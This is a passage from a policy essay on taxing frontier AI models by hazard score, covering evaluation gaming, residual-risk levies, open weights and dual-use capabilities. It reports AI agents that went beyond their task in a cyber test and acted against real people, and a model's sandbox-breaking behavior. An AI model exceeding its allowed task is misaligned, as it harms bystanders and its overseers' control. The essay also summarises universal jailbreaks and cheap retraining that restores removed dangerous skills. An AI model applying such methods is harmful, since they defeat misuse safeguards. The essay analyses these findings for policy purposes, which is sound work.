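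Under a better rule, the authority would collect the extra tax, with interest, when further testing supports a higher score, and would penalize only conduct it can prove, such as withholding a result or submitting the wrong version. This would protect honest developers but miss the kind of quiet bias that Behn and colleagues found.

A large penalty also fails to deter a company that can't pay it. If a developer with $300 million in assets hides $200 million of tax, a 20% chance of detection gives it an expected loss of at most $60 million, however large the penalty. The chance of detection would have to exceed two thirds for the expected loss to be greater than the tax hidden. Personal liability can help, because managers have something to lose even if the company is nearly bankrupt. US courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison for their roles in the company's emissions cheating.

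### Raising the chance of detection

The most direct remedy is for the assessor to do its own elicitation, using scaffolds the developer did not choose and a version of the model without safeguards. The assessor could also choose which snapshot to test and verify that it matches what customers use. An outside check may help in banking, where Behn and colleagues found less understatement for the few borrowers with external credit ratings. They suggest that banks feared a supervisor would notice the discrepancy.

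If the two sides' results differ, the higher one is often more informative, because a model rarely completes a hard task by accident. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds. But always basing the tax on the higher of two equally good tests, each with an error of 5 points, would overstate the score by 2.8 points on average and add about $14 million to an honest developer's tax. The assessor could subtract the average overstatement from the score.

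The developer should not be able to predict the checks. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a simulation study, includes a design that randomises audits without raising their expected number and adds a backstop based on observed harm. An assessor could draw its tasks at random from a secret pool, but it would still know less about the model than the developer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for bringing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, so the developer and assessor may have good reasons to keep their best techniques from each other.

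Taxing untested models at the top score of 100 would stop developers from skipping the test, since a developer whose model would score 55 saves $225 million by having it tested. But the rule would not prevent a bad test. It could also ruin a small company whose harmless model is waiting for an assessor, so the law would need to set a deadline for the assessor as well as for the developer.

Reassessing a model after release can catch capabilities that the first test missed. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that developers and users often discover unexpected capabilities at this stage. Incidents can also provide evidence, such as one OpenAI describes in which AI agents taking a cyber test compromised another company's systems, showing an ability outside a practice network. The EU now collects real fuel consumption data from meters in new cars for a similar purpose. But those meters directly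 measure what the government wants to know, while a model's ordinary use provides little evidence about rare and dangerous tasks. Waiting for serious misuse to reveal a capability would also defeat the purpose of the levy. When field evidence does raise a score, the authority must still decide whether the developer hid the capability or was unaware of it.

Employees may know whether an understatement was deliberate. The US tax authority generally pays whistleblowers 15 to 30% of what it collects in large cases. If a developer evaded $100 million in tax and the penalty were four times that amount (f = 4), the authority would collect $500 million and the informant would receive $75 million to $150 million. Suppose ten employees know about the deception and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. Raising the chance of detection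 from 20% to 40% lowers the f needed for deterrence from 4 to 1.5. In practice, colleagues with valuable shares in the company may all stay silent together. Rewards also work best against a deliberate scheme, since an employee may see nothing to report in a test that was just less thorough than it could have been.

An assessor could also compare a developer's reported scores with its marketing claims, which are easy to collect. The interest rates that German banks charged reflected risk better than the estimates they sent to the regulator, and a developer's statements to customers might likewise reflect capability better than its reports to the assessor. Anthropic, for example, says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released". If a developer advertised such an improvement and then reported a lower cyber score than for its previous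 model, the assessor would have good reason to investigate. Marketing claims should not set the tax, because they are vague and mostly concern useful work. If advertising a capability raised a developer's tax, the developer would also advertise more cautiously, and customers would learn less about what they were buying.

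## Taxing what a model could do or the risk left after safeguards

Even with an accurate hazard score, a legislature must decide what to tax. So far models B and C have each owed $200 million, although only B's developer can block a dangerous request. The legislature could keep that result by taxing raw capability, which is what a model can do with its safeguards removed. Or it could tax residual risk, which is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards, security and limits on access.

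Let H be the full charge for the hazard score and m the share of the risk that safeguards remove:

raw-capability levy = H

residual-risk levy = H × (1 − m)

If B's safeguards remove three quarters of the risk, m is 0.75 and the developer owes $50 million. Anyone who downloads C can strip out its safeguards, so its m is zero and its developer still owes $200 million.

B's safeguards only work while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A thief could use B as freely as anyone can use C. If q is the chance that someone has stolen the weights:

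residual-risk levy with theft = H × (1 − m × (1 − q))

If q is 10%, B's charge rises to $65 million. Halving the chance of theft would then save the developer $7.5 million, and raising m from 0.75 to 0.85 would save $18 million. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so the risk accumulates. If the chance of theft is 10% each year, the chance that B has been stolen reaches 27% after three years, and its annual charge would be about $91 million.

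The main argument for the residual base is that, under the raw levy, the developer would save no tax by improving its safeguards or security. It could cut its bill only by making the model less capable, even if blocking harmful requests would prevent as much harm at a lower cost.

The raw base is steadier. H changes when the model or the test changes, while m also depends on filters, staff and what attackers have recently learned. With the earlier test error of 5 points, the standard deviation of B's raw bill is $25 million, or 12.5% of the correct amount. If m also has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the residual bill is about $21 million, or 42% of the correct amount, ignoring theft. The raw levy also needs no estimate of q, because it charges every developer as if thieves already had the weights. This accounts for theft but overcharges companies with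 good security.

### How well safeguards hold up

AISI has attacked the safeguards of leading models in partnership with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025 and reports a universal jailbreak for every system AISI tested. A universal jailbreak is a way past the safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. The answers AISI obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

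For an expert with unlimited time, then, m was close to zero. But the time an expert needed to defeat the safeguards rose from 10 minutes for one leading model to over 7 hours for another released six months later, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily. Protection was often much weaker for other hazards, and some very recent systems were weakly protected in general.

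An assessor can't infer the strength of a model's safeguards from its hazard score. AISI found little correlation between models' general capability and their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and it attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort a developer puts into them. An assessor would therefore have to measure m separately for each model and each hazard.

The differences between developers were still large in July 2026, when the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimates ranged from $58 to more than $14,000, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two best-protected models. A raw levy would ignore this hundredfold difference. FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not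 a clean bill of health", since it tried only some of the possible attacks.

The value of m also depends on how persistent the attackers are. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they have 10 attempts. If the attempts are independent, each has about a 6.7% chance of success. Suppose that m is simply the share of attackers who fail:

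| Attempts per attacker | m | B's residual charge, ignoring theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | $13m |
| 10 | 0.50 | $100m |
| 50 | 0.03 | $194m |

The safeguards are the same in all three rows. A developer that quickly bans suspicious accounts can limit the number of attempts, so the assessor would have to test the bans as well as the filters.

Safeguards can also improve or fail within days. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that researchers consistently find ways around safeguards and that companies can usually fix flaws they know about. They add that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report flaws. A residual levy could make this worse, because a developer whose tax rose with every reported flaw would prefer that nobody looked for flaws. The law could lower m only for flaws that stay open beyond a set repair period,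 but shorter failures would then go untaxed.

### Estimating m

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) comes closest to a method for measuring the risk left after safeguards. Specialists write requests that a novice would need answered to cause large-scale harm. A red team, paid for getting past the safeguards, tries to obtain the answers, and the developer records how long this takes. A separate test estimates how much time account bans add.

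The method treats safeguards as a delay. A novice can still get help, but needs longer, and many will give up first. Experts estimate how much time novices would be willing to spend and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The developer can then compare the average chance of success, P, in three situations: with no model, with an unprotected model and with a protected one. Clymer and colleagues use the comparison to estimate risk in absolute terms, but m follows from it:

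m = 1 − (P with protected model − P with no model) ÷ (P with unprotected model − P with no model)

If the chance is 5% without the model, 15% with the unprotected model and 7.5% with the protected one, the unprotected model adds 10 percentage points and the protected one adds 2.5, so m is 0.75.

The other two factors in expected harm, the number of attempts and the damage per success, cancel out of m if they are the same in all three situations. That would help an assessor a great deal, since these are among the hardest numbers to estimate. But more people might try to misuse a model without safeguards, and then the formula would understate how much safeguards reduce harm.

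Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards. With their example figures, risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because a novice's project takes a long time. A levy based on the average m over the year would suit a hazard that develops this slowly. If B's m were 0.75 for ten months and zero for two, the developer would owe $75 million before any charge for theft. The average would be a poor measure of the risk from attacks that take only days, a case Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. B's safeguards would probably remove a smaller share of the risk from a well-funded group.

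### Credits for verified safeguards

A compromise would charge H in full and give the developer a credit for the safeguards it can prove:

bill = H × (1 − verified m)

If the assessor accepts the whole of m, the developer owes the same as under the residual levy. The difference is that the developer has to prove its safeguards work to get the credit. B's developer would owe $200 million if it submitted no evidence, and $100 million if the assessor could confirm only that the safeguards remove half the risk. The credit could expire after six months unless the developer passed a new test. The law could also cap the credit at, say, 60% of H, so that B's developer always paid at least $80 million to account for the risk of theft and undiscovered flaws.

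A developer that gains from a low hazard score also gains from a high m, so it would want a weak red team. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying the red team large sums for success and making sure its members own no shares in the company.

Other proposals would give credits for spending on safety. In its *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a 25% tax credit for qualifying investments in AI security research and responsible development. A developer that spent $40 million would get back $10 million whether or not its safeguards worked. Tax officials can check spending far more easily than m, but a developer whose cheap safeguards worked well would get no extra credit for it.

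In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the published version of Arbel's proposal for safety credits, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the working paper, explains that the research credit is modelled on the US credit for rare-disease drugs, which companies would otherwise neglect. It would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as robustness tests, and become more precise as the field matures. The credit for buyers would depend on recognised safety standards.

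The penalties in this proposal come closer to pricing risk. Companies would pay a surcharge for preventable safety risks and return earlier tax benefits after a significant failure. The money would fund independent safety research and better benchmarks. Recapturing tax benefits would work well with a credit for verified safeguards. If B's developer had received $150 million for protections that never worked, the government could reclaim the money, and that possibility would discourage exaggerated claims about m.

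One difficulty is "safety-washing", or passing off other work as safety work. Arbel would rely on the US tax authority's experience with research credits, along with detailed documentation and industry benchmarks. That experience should help officials decide whether a salary paid for research, but not whether a filter can stop a determined attacker. Narotzki notes that the working paper acknowledges that officials lack this expertise and that companies may move abroad. Without a gross charge, credits would also give C's developer little reason to keep dangerous weights private.

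### Damages after a near miss

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and former advocate of carbon taxes, would use lawsuits to make AI companies pay for the risks they create. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the interviewer Daniel Filan raised the idea of taxing models that show a certain number of dangerous capabilities. Weil objected that a tax should distinguish companies that take more precautions. He said "we want to tax misalignment", meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. A tax on the risk left after safeguards would partly answer his objection.

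Weil's other objection applies to both tax bases. Nobody can yet assess how risky a system is before its release, and a government that could do so might decide whether to allow the release instead of taxing the system. Weil grants that a tax could still be useful if the benefits were uncertain.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful. They would also pay punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, if a small accident showed that they had risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate. In Weil's hypothetical example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial that harms each of them by $100,000. A court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each victim receives $20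 million in punitive damages. At $5 million a point, the levy treats B as a 0.02% risk of such a catastrophe before safeguards, a tenth of the risk in Weil's example.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

punitive damages for one victim = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss that courts can compensate. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable harms. In the drug trial, each victim has a hundredth of the loss, so if EP/EA is 1, each gets a hundredth of $2 billion, or $20 million.

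Weil suggests using model evaluations to estimate N. For each route to catastrophe, one set of evaluations would estimate the chance that the model could follow it, and another the chance that it would if it could. Multiplying these chances by the harm for each route and adding up the results gives a lower bound, since evaluators will miss some routes. The first set measures something close to raw capability, and both sets together come closer to measuring residual risk. Courts would therefore need much the same science as the levy.

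According to Weil, a jury would estimate the risk better than a regulator because it would know how the system had failed. But Weil also wants N to reflect what a reasonable developer could have known at the time, so evaluators shouldn't raise their probabilities just because an accident happened. The accident would mainly help them choose which routes to examine, a smaller advantage than full hindsight.

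Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whom Weil was answering, see liability as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. They doubt that it can handle very large harms, and worry that courts will adapt too slowly and that liability without fault will hinder innovation. Weil replies that legislation could settle the rules in advance and require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. The premiums would resemble a capability levy, with insurers assessing the models. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) also responds to Kevin Frazier, another legal scholar, who thinks it is too early to rely on existing liability law while norms for AI are still forming.

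The proposal depends on near misses being common. *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. In the AXRP interview, Weil put current insurance limits at about $10 billion, so punitive damages could cover a $10 trillion catastrophe at that ratio. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they could cover only $100 billion. A levy doesn't have this problem because it applies every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. US law is another obstacle, because it requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages and courts resist awards that are many times the victim's loss. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the loss.

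Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reject corrective taxes as a complete solution for a different reason. In their economic model, such taxes don't achieve the best outcome because people disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a controlled trial and use its results to approve or withdraw the system. A levy also requires tests, but the developer still decides whether to release.

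### Models with open weights

Publishing B's weights would raise its developer's tax from $65 million to $200 million under the residual levy but would not change it under the raw levy.

Some developers of open models accept that they need stricter limits. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights. They argue that capability thresholds should be more conservative for open models because developers can't monitor use, reverse a release or make users install a fix. Retraining a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safeguards by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes fundamental limits on how thoroughly anyone can safeguard and monitor such models.

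Some training methods aim to make safeguards harder to remove, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no mention of them in the documentation of any model it analysed. Some developers may have used them without documenting it. Until an assessor can verify such methods, zero is a sensible starting value for C's m, and C's developer could reduce the tax mainly by removing the dangerous capability from the model.

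Zero may still be too harsh for the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the added risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. They also list benefits that the developer can't charge for, such as independent safety research and cyber defences that organisations can run on their own machines. A corrective tax should account for these benefits, perhaps through a separate subsidy, because lowering C's hazard score would conceal the danger.

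B's developer can stop paying an annual tax by withdrawing its model, but C's developer can't withdraw a model it has already released, so the annual bill would continue without changing its behavior. A single charge at release, covering the expected harm over several years, would make the developer face the full cost while it can still decide whether to release the model. If the harm lasted three years at $200 million a year, the charge would be $600 million before discounting, which would probably amount to a ban for a company that gives its model away.

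The number of years to count depends on how quickly other open models catch up. AISI found that two recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. B's safeguards may therefore delay wide access to a cyber capability by only a few months. AISI argues that even a delay is valuable because defenders can use it to prepare.

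### Models used only inside the company

Suppose B's developer never offers the model to customers. It would still owe $200 million under the raw levy, despite earning nothing from sales. Outsiders could misuse the model only if they stole it, so the residual levy, with m set at 1 and q at 10%, would be $20 million.

That $20 million covers only theft, but a model can do harm without a thief or a malicious customer. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents went beyond their task during a cyber test and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. It counts the incident as one of several across the sector.

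Automated AI research is a hazard mainly when the developer's own staff use the model inside the company. Filters that block customers' questions about weapons do nothing to reduce that hazard. The assessor would need a separate m for internal use, based on safeguards such as monitoring, limits on the model's access and the company's ability to shut it down. If the hazard score is right, $20 million would be far too little to charge for a model that runs much of a company's research with weak supervision.

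The tax should therefore start when the company begins using the model for real work. If it started only at release, a developer could use its strongest model internally for a year, build a successor with it and owe nothing. But charging the full raw amount from the first day of internal use would give the developer a reason to release early, because it would owe $200 million whether or not it released the model and would need revenue to pay the tax.

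## Capabilities that are both useful and dangerous

The raw levy and the residual levy are both based only on harm. But many skills that raise a hazard score are dual use, meaning they are also useful, so a developer that cuts its tax bill by removing them may take away something the public needs.

### Finding flaws in software and encryption

When someone discovers a software flaw, attackers can use it to break in and maintainers can fix it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026) that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

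Anthropic describes the ability to find software flaws as both a danger and a benefit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company's policy framework lists finding flaws at scale among four catastrophic risks and cites its model Mythos Preview as evidence. But when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, it called the same capabilities "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws in important software".

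The skill also seems to come with general progress. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train the model for this. They attribute it to better coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. Taxing this capability would therefore partly tax general programming ability.

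Finding flaws and exploiting them may still be partly separable. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws in Anthropic's own test, but well behind at turning them into attacks. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. General weakness probably doesn't explain the gap, since Anthropic's system card describes the two models as comparable at AI research. To be sure of the cause, researchers would need a version of Opus 5 that differed only in its training on attacks. The gap also closed quickly. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* described Opus 5.5 as the company's most capable cyber model yet.

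In cryptography, it can be hard to tell in advance whether a discovery will help attackers or defenders. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. No product used HAWK, and its designers withdrew it from the US standards agency's evaluation (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). The same attack would have been far more dangerous if banks and governments had already adopted the scheme.

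The November results concern lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. They include a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the basis of the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and other findings that strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break their smallest versions. The attack matters because security would grow more slowly than expected if designers enlarged each structured component. The standards instead keep that size fixed and add more components. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) agrees that the results do not break lattice cryptography, but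 CIRG expects the attack to improve.

A test of whether a model can find new attacks on encryption would score this work highly. It would not count as benefits the reassurance about unstructured lattices or the discovery of HAWK's weakness before anyone relied on it.

### Medicine and weapons

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed for biological weapons. One public set of test questions on such weapons covers reverse genetics, which vaccine researchers use, and viral vectors, which are viruses that doctors use in gene therapy to carry genes into cells.

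Useful and dangerous capabilities overlap only partly. Few hospitals need advice on spreading a pathogen, so a tax that led developers to remove such advice would do little harm to medicine. The harm would be much greater if the tax applied to knowledge of how viruses mutate.

### When a tax equal to the harm goes too far

A charge on hazard is also a charge on benefit when the developer can't reduce one without the other. Suppose that removing one hazard point costs the developer r in revenue, costs the public b in benefits that nobody pays for, and prevents harm worth h. Then:

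the developer removes the point if: tax > r

removing it is worthwhile if: h > r + b

If the tax equals h, the two rules agree in every case only when b is zero. A method that removes just the dangerous part of a skill would make both r and b small, and the tax would work as intended. Without such a method, the developer may remove too much.

A model's dangerous capabilities can also bring large benefits that its developer isn't paid for. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Repairing the flaw protects everyone who runs OpenBSD, most of whom pay Anthropic nothing.

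The table shows three hypothetical capabilities. Revenue is what the developer earns after its other costs, and total value is revenue plus unpriced benefit minus expected harm.

| Capability | Revenue | Unpriced benefit | Expected harm | Total value | Developer's choice with a tax equal to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | $60m | $90m | $100m | +$50m | remove |
| Testing encryption | $120m | $90m | $100m | +$110m | keep |
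| Advanced virology | $10m | $30m | $200m | −$160m | remove |

Without a tax, the developer would keep all three capabilities, including the virology capability, which does much more harm than good. With the tax, the developer removes that capability but also removes the flaw-finding one, because keeping it would cost $100 million and it earns only $60 million. Society loses $50 million of value when the flaw-finding capability is removed.

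The government has measured the harm correctly here but ignored the benefit to others that the developer isn't paid for. If it charged the harm minus this benefit, the developer would pay $10 million for the flaw-finding capability and keep it. The developer would still remove the virology capability, which would cost $170 million to keep. The government should not deduct revenue from the charge, because the developer already takes revenue into account.

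### Filtering the training data

The levy would do less damage if developers could remove dangerous skills precisely. One way is to leave the relevant material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. The strongest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. On one of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous topics. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. A more selective filter, in which a small model reviewed the flagged documents, used less than 1% of the training compute.

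Removing individual tokens from training data can be more precise than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut in compute. The token filter slightly reduced performance in biology, the nearest subject, but not in other sciences or the humanities.

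These experiments measure lost performance outside the removed subject and treat everything within that subject as unwanted. For a dual-use skill, much of the lost benefit is within the subject. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models. Performance on other proteins barely changed, but the largest model became noticeably worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, which is also a loss for vaccine designers.

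How well filtering holds up depends on who controls the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, while earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data and the skill to use it. In their own experiment, restoring the largest protein model's performance cost $47 to $79.

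The cost of restoring the skill rose roughly in proportion to model size between the two largest protein models. If that continued, restoring it in a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $16,000 to $26,000. This is a very long extrapolation from models of a different kind, but the estimate is tiny compared with a $200 million tax bill. A downloadable model like C should therefore get a lower hazard score for filtering only if the score stays low after the assessor tries to retrain the model. The same test would help expose faked removal.

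Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered dangerous questions well when given a relevant scientific abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this could be useful for a hosted model, because a developer could give trusted users a database of the withheld knowledge.

### Unlearning

A developer can also train a finished model to forget a subject, which is called unlearning. This can work well at first. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. In ordinary tests, it worked about as well as filtering and had similarly small effects on general abilities. It also made the model worse at using dangerous information that a user supplied.

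Circuit breaking quickly stopped working after the model was trained further, even on harmless encyclopedia text. Rathi and Radford found that reversing another unlearning method took one-thirteenth as many tokens as reversing their strongest filter. Unlearning is therefore better suited to a hosted model whose users can't retrain it than to one with downloadable weights.

### Separate versions and vetted users

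Filtering leaves every user with a model that lacks the skill. Training a second model for hospitals or security companies would keep the benefit, but it could double the cost. Roland and colleagues propose a cheaper method called GRAM, which confines knowledge of each dual-use subject to its own removable module during a single training run. They tested it with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. GRAM produced five versions of a model that closely matched five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute.

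The models lost little general ability, but the removal was incomplete. In a simpler test on children's stories, one version still handled a removed topic about as well as an ordinary model trained with 61% of the compute. Removal became more effective as models grew, up to 5 billion parameters, which is far below frontier size. GRAM resisted retraining better than unlearning did, but the attackers had only half a million tokens, about 1/600 as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. Someone who stole the whole model could switch the modules back on, though a developer that publishes the weights could delete the modules first.

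Anthropic's Fable and Mythos versions, by contrast, differ only in their safeguards, so both still have the capability. Since October 2026, the company has offered security professionals three levels of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models block most cyber work. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean forum's summary, says that higher levels have fewer blocks but stricter identity and security checks. Individual researchers can apply for the defensive level, but only organisations can get the access needed for simulated attacks.

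Restricting a model to vetted users doesn't change the model, so how much it reduces the hazard depends on who gets access and what other models are available. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on the CyberGym benchmark and the publicly released GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Restricting Mythos Preview alone may therefore have prevented little harm.

Restrictions also burden honest users, and developers can sometimes reduce that burden. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, although Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. If so, the earlier safeguards were blocking many requests without making anyone safer. Access can also be interrupted. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity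 AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored some organisations' access to Mythos in June after getting permission from the US government.

### Taxes that changed the product

Governments already tax some products whose benefits and harms can be separated. The United States taxes spirits at up to $13.50 per proof gallon (a gallon that is half alcohol), or $27 per gallon of pure alcohol. Alcohol is exempt if the producer has denatured it by adding chemicals that make it unfit to drink. The tax therefore applies to drinks without making solvents and disinfectants more expensive.

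Anyone may buy completely denatured alcohol, but makers of perfumes and some medicines can't use it because they need milder additives. They can get a permit to buy specially denatured alcohol instead. An AI tax could likewise exempt a model whose dangerous skill has been removed and offer a lower rate for supplying the full skill to licensed users.

Removing a dangerous skill from a model, like denaturing alcohol, has to be hard to reverse. During Prohibition, bootleggers stole industrial alcohol and hired chemists to purify it. The government responded by requiring more poisonous additives, and people died from drinking alcohol that still contained them. If someone can restore a dangerous skill to an open model for $80, removing it gives about as much protection as denaturing alcohol that anyone can purify at home.

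The UK soft drinks levy shows how strongly a tax can change a product. The government announced it in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018, at 18p a litre for drinks with 5 to 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 24p for sweeter ones. Public Health England found that the average sugar content of drinks covered by the levy fell by 43.7% between 2015 and 2019. Sales of those drinks rose by 14.9%, but the total amount of sugar they contained fell by 35.4%. Sugar in foods covered only by a voluntary programme fell by about 3%, though sugar is often harder to replace in food.

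Many manufacturers changed their recipes before the tax began, and the Treasury cut its first-year revenue forecast from £520 million to £240 million, which was a sign of the tax's success. The threshold also encouraged recipes just below 5 grams, and the government plans to lower it to 4.5 grams in 2028.

Drinks makers had an easier task than AI developers because they could measure sugar precisely, and customers kept buying when they replaced it with sweeteners. Opus 5 is some evidence that a model can sometimes keep a useful skill while having less of the dangerous one, but AI developers have no general equivalent of a sweetener.

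### Paying for the benefit

A subsidy could cover the benefits that the market doesn't pay for. If the government paid the developer in the table $90 million for defensive work and charged it $100 million for the harm, the developer would keep the flaw-finding capability and make $50 million. Paying for each repaired flaw would be easier to administer than estimating the whole benefit. At $10,000 per repair, the developer would earn the $90 million by repairing 9,000 flaws.

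Payment should depend on repairing software flaws because finding them is no longer the main difficulty. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 searching OpenBSD and found several dozen problems. But when Carlini and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found across all projects. Rewarding discoveries could leave volunteer maintainers with more reports than they can handle.

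This approach works less well in biology, where a vaccine may arrive years after the model helped develop it. In cryptography, some of the most useful results are failed attacks, and CIRG urges AI companies to publish which systems they failed to break and how hard they tried. A subsidy could pay for such reports, though the government would have to check that the attempts were serious.

A lower tax rate for vetted access could keep most of the benefit without a large subsidy. Suppose limiting the flaw-finding capability to vetted users cuts harm from $100 million to $20 million, unpriced benefit from $90 million to $72 million, and revenue from $60 million to $40 million. If the tax fell to $20 million, the developer would make $20 million, so it would keep the capability. Revenue plus unpriced benefit, minus harm, would be $92 million, compared with $50 million if the developer offered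 the capability to everyone.

These figures assume that vetting excludes most attackers and few defenders. A developer would have a reason to approve doubtful customers, since each one brings in revenue at the lower rate. The assessor would therefore have to audit the approvals. Vetting could also exclude volunteers who maintain important software but can't meet the security requirements.

### Taxing only the unnecessary hazard

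A more ambitious levy would exempt the hazard that a useful task requires:

taxed hazard = measured score − lowest possible score for a model equally good at the useful task

Suppose two models find flaws equally well, but one has a hazard score of 60 and the other 45. At least 15 of the more dangerous model's points are unnecessary, so its developer would owe $75 million rather than the $200 million due under the ordinary levy. The developer could avoid the tax by making its model more like the safer one, much as drinks makers avoided theirs by changing their recipes.

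The main objection is that nobody can measure the lowest possible score, only the lowest that some developer has achieved so far. The first model with a new skill would have no safer equivalent, so the tax might be zero when the hazard was newest. Roland and colleagues also warn that where dangerous and useful capabilities overlap substantially, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method.

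Developers would also argue about which task counts. Repairing software may not require a working attack, but an authorised test of a company's defences often does. A developer that chose the defence test could claim that almost all of its model's hazard was necessary. Test error would make the dispute worse, because the bill depends on the difference between two uncertain scores. If each score had the earlier error of 5 points, a $75 million bill would have an error of about $35 million.

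This would not be a good tax base on its own, even if it were measured perfectly. If the virology capability in the table could not do its useful work without all of its hazard, the developer would owe no tax and keep the capability, although it causes $160 million more harm than it is worth.

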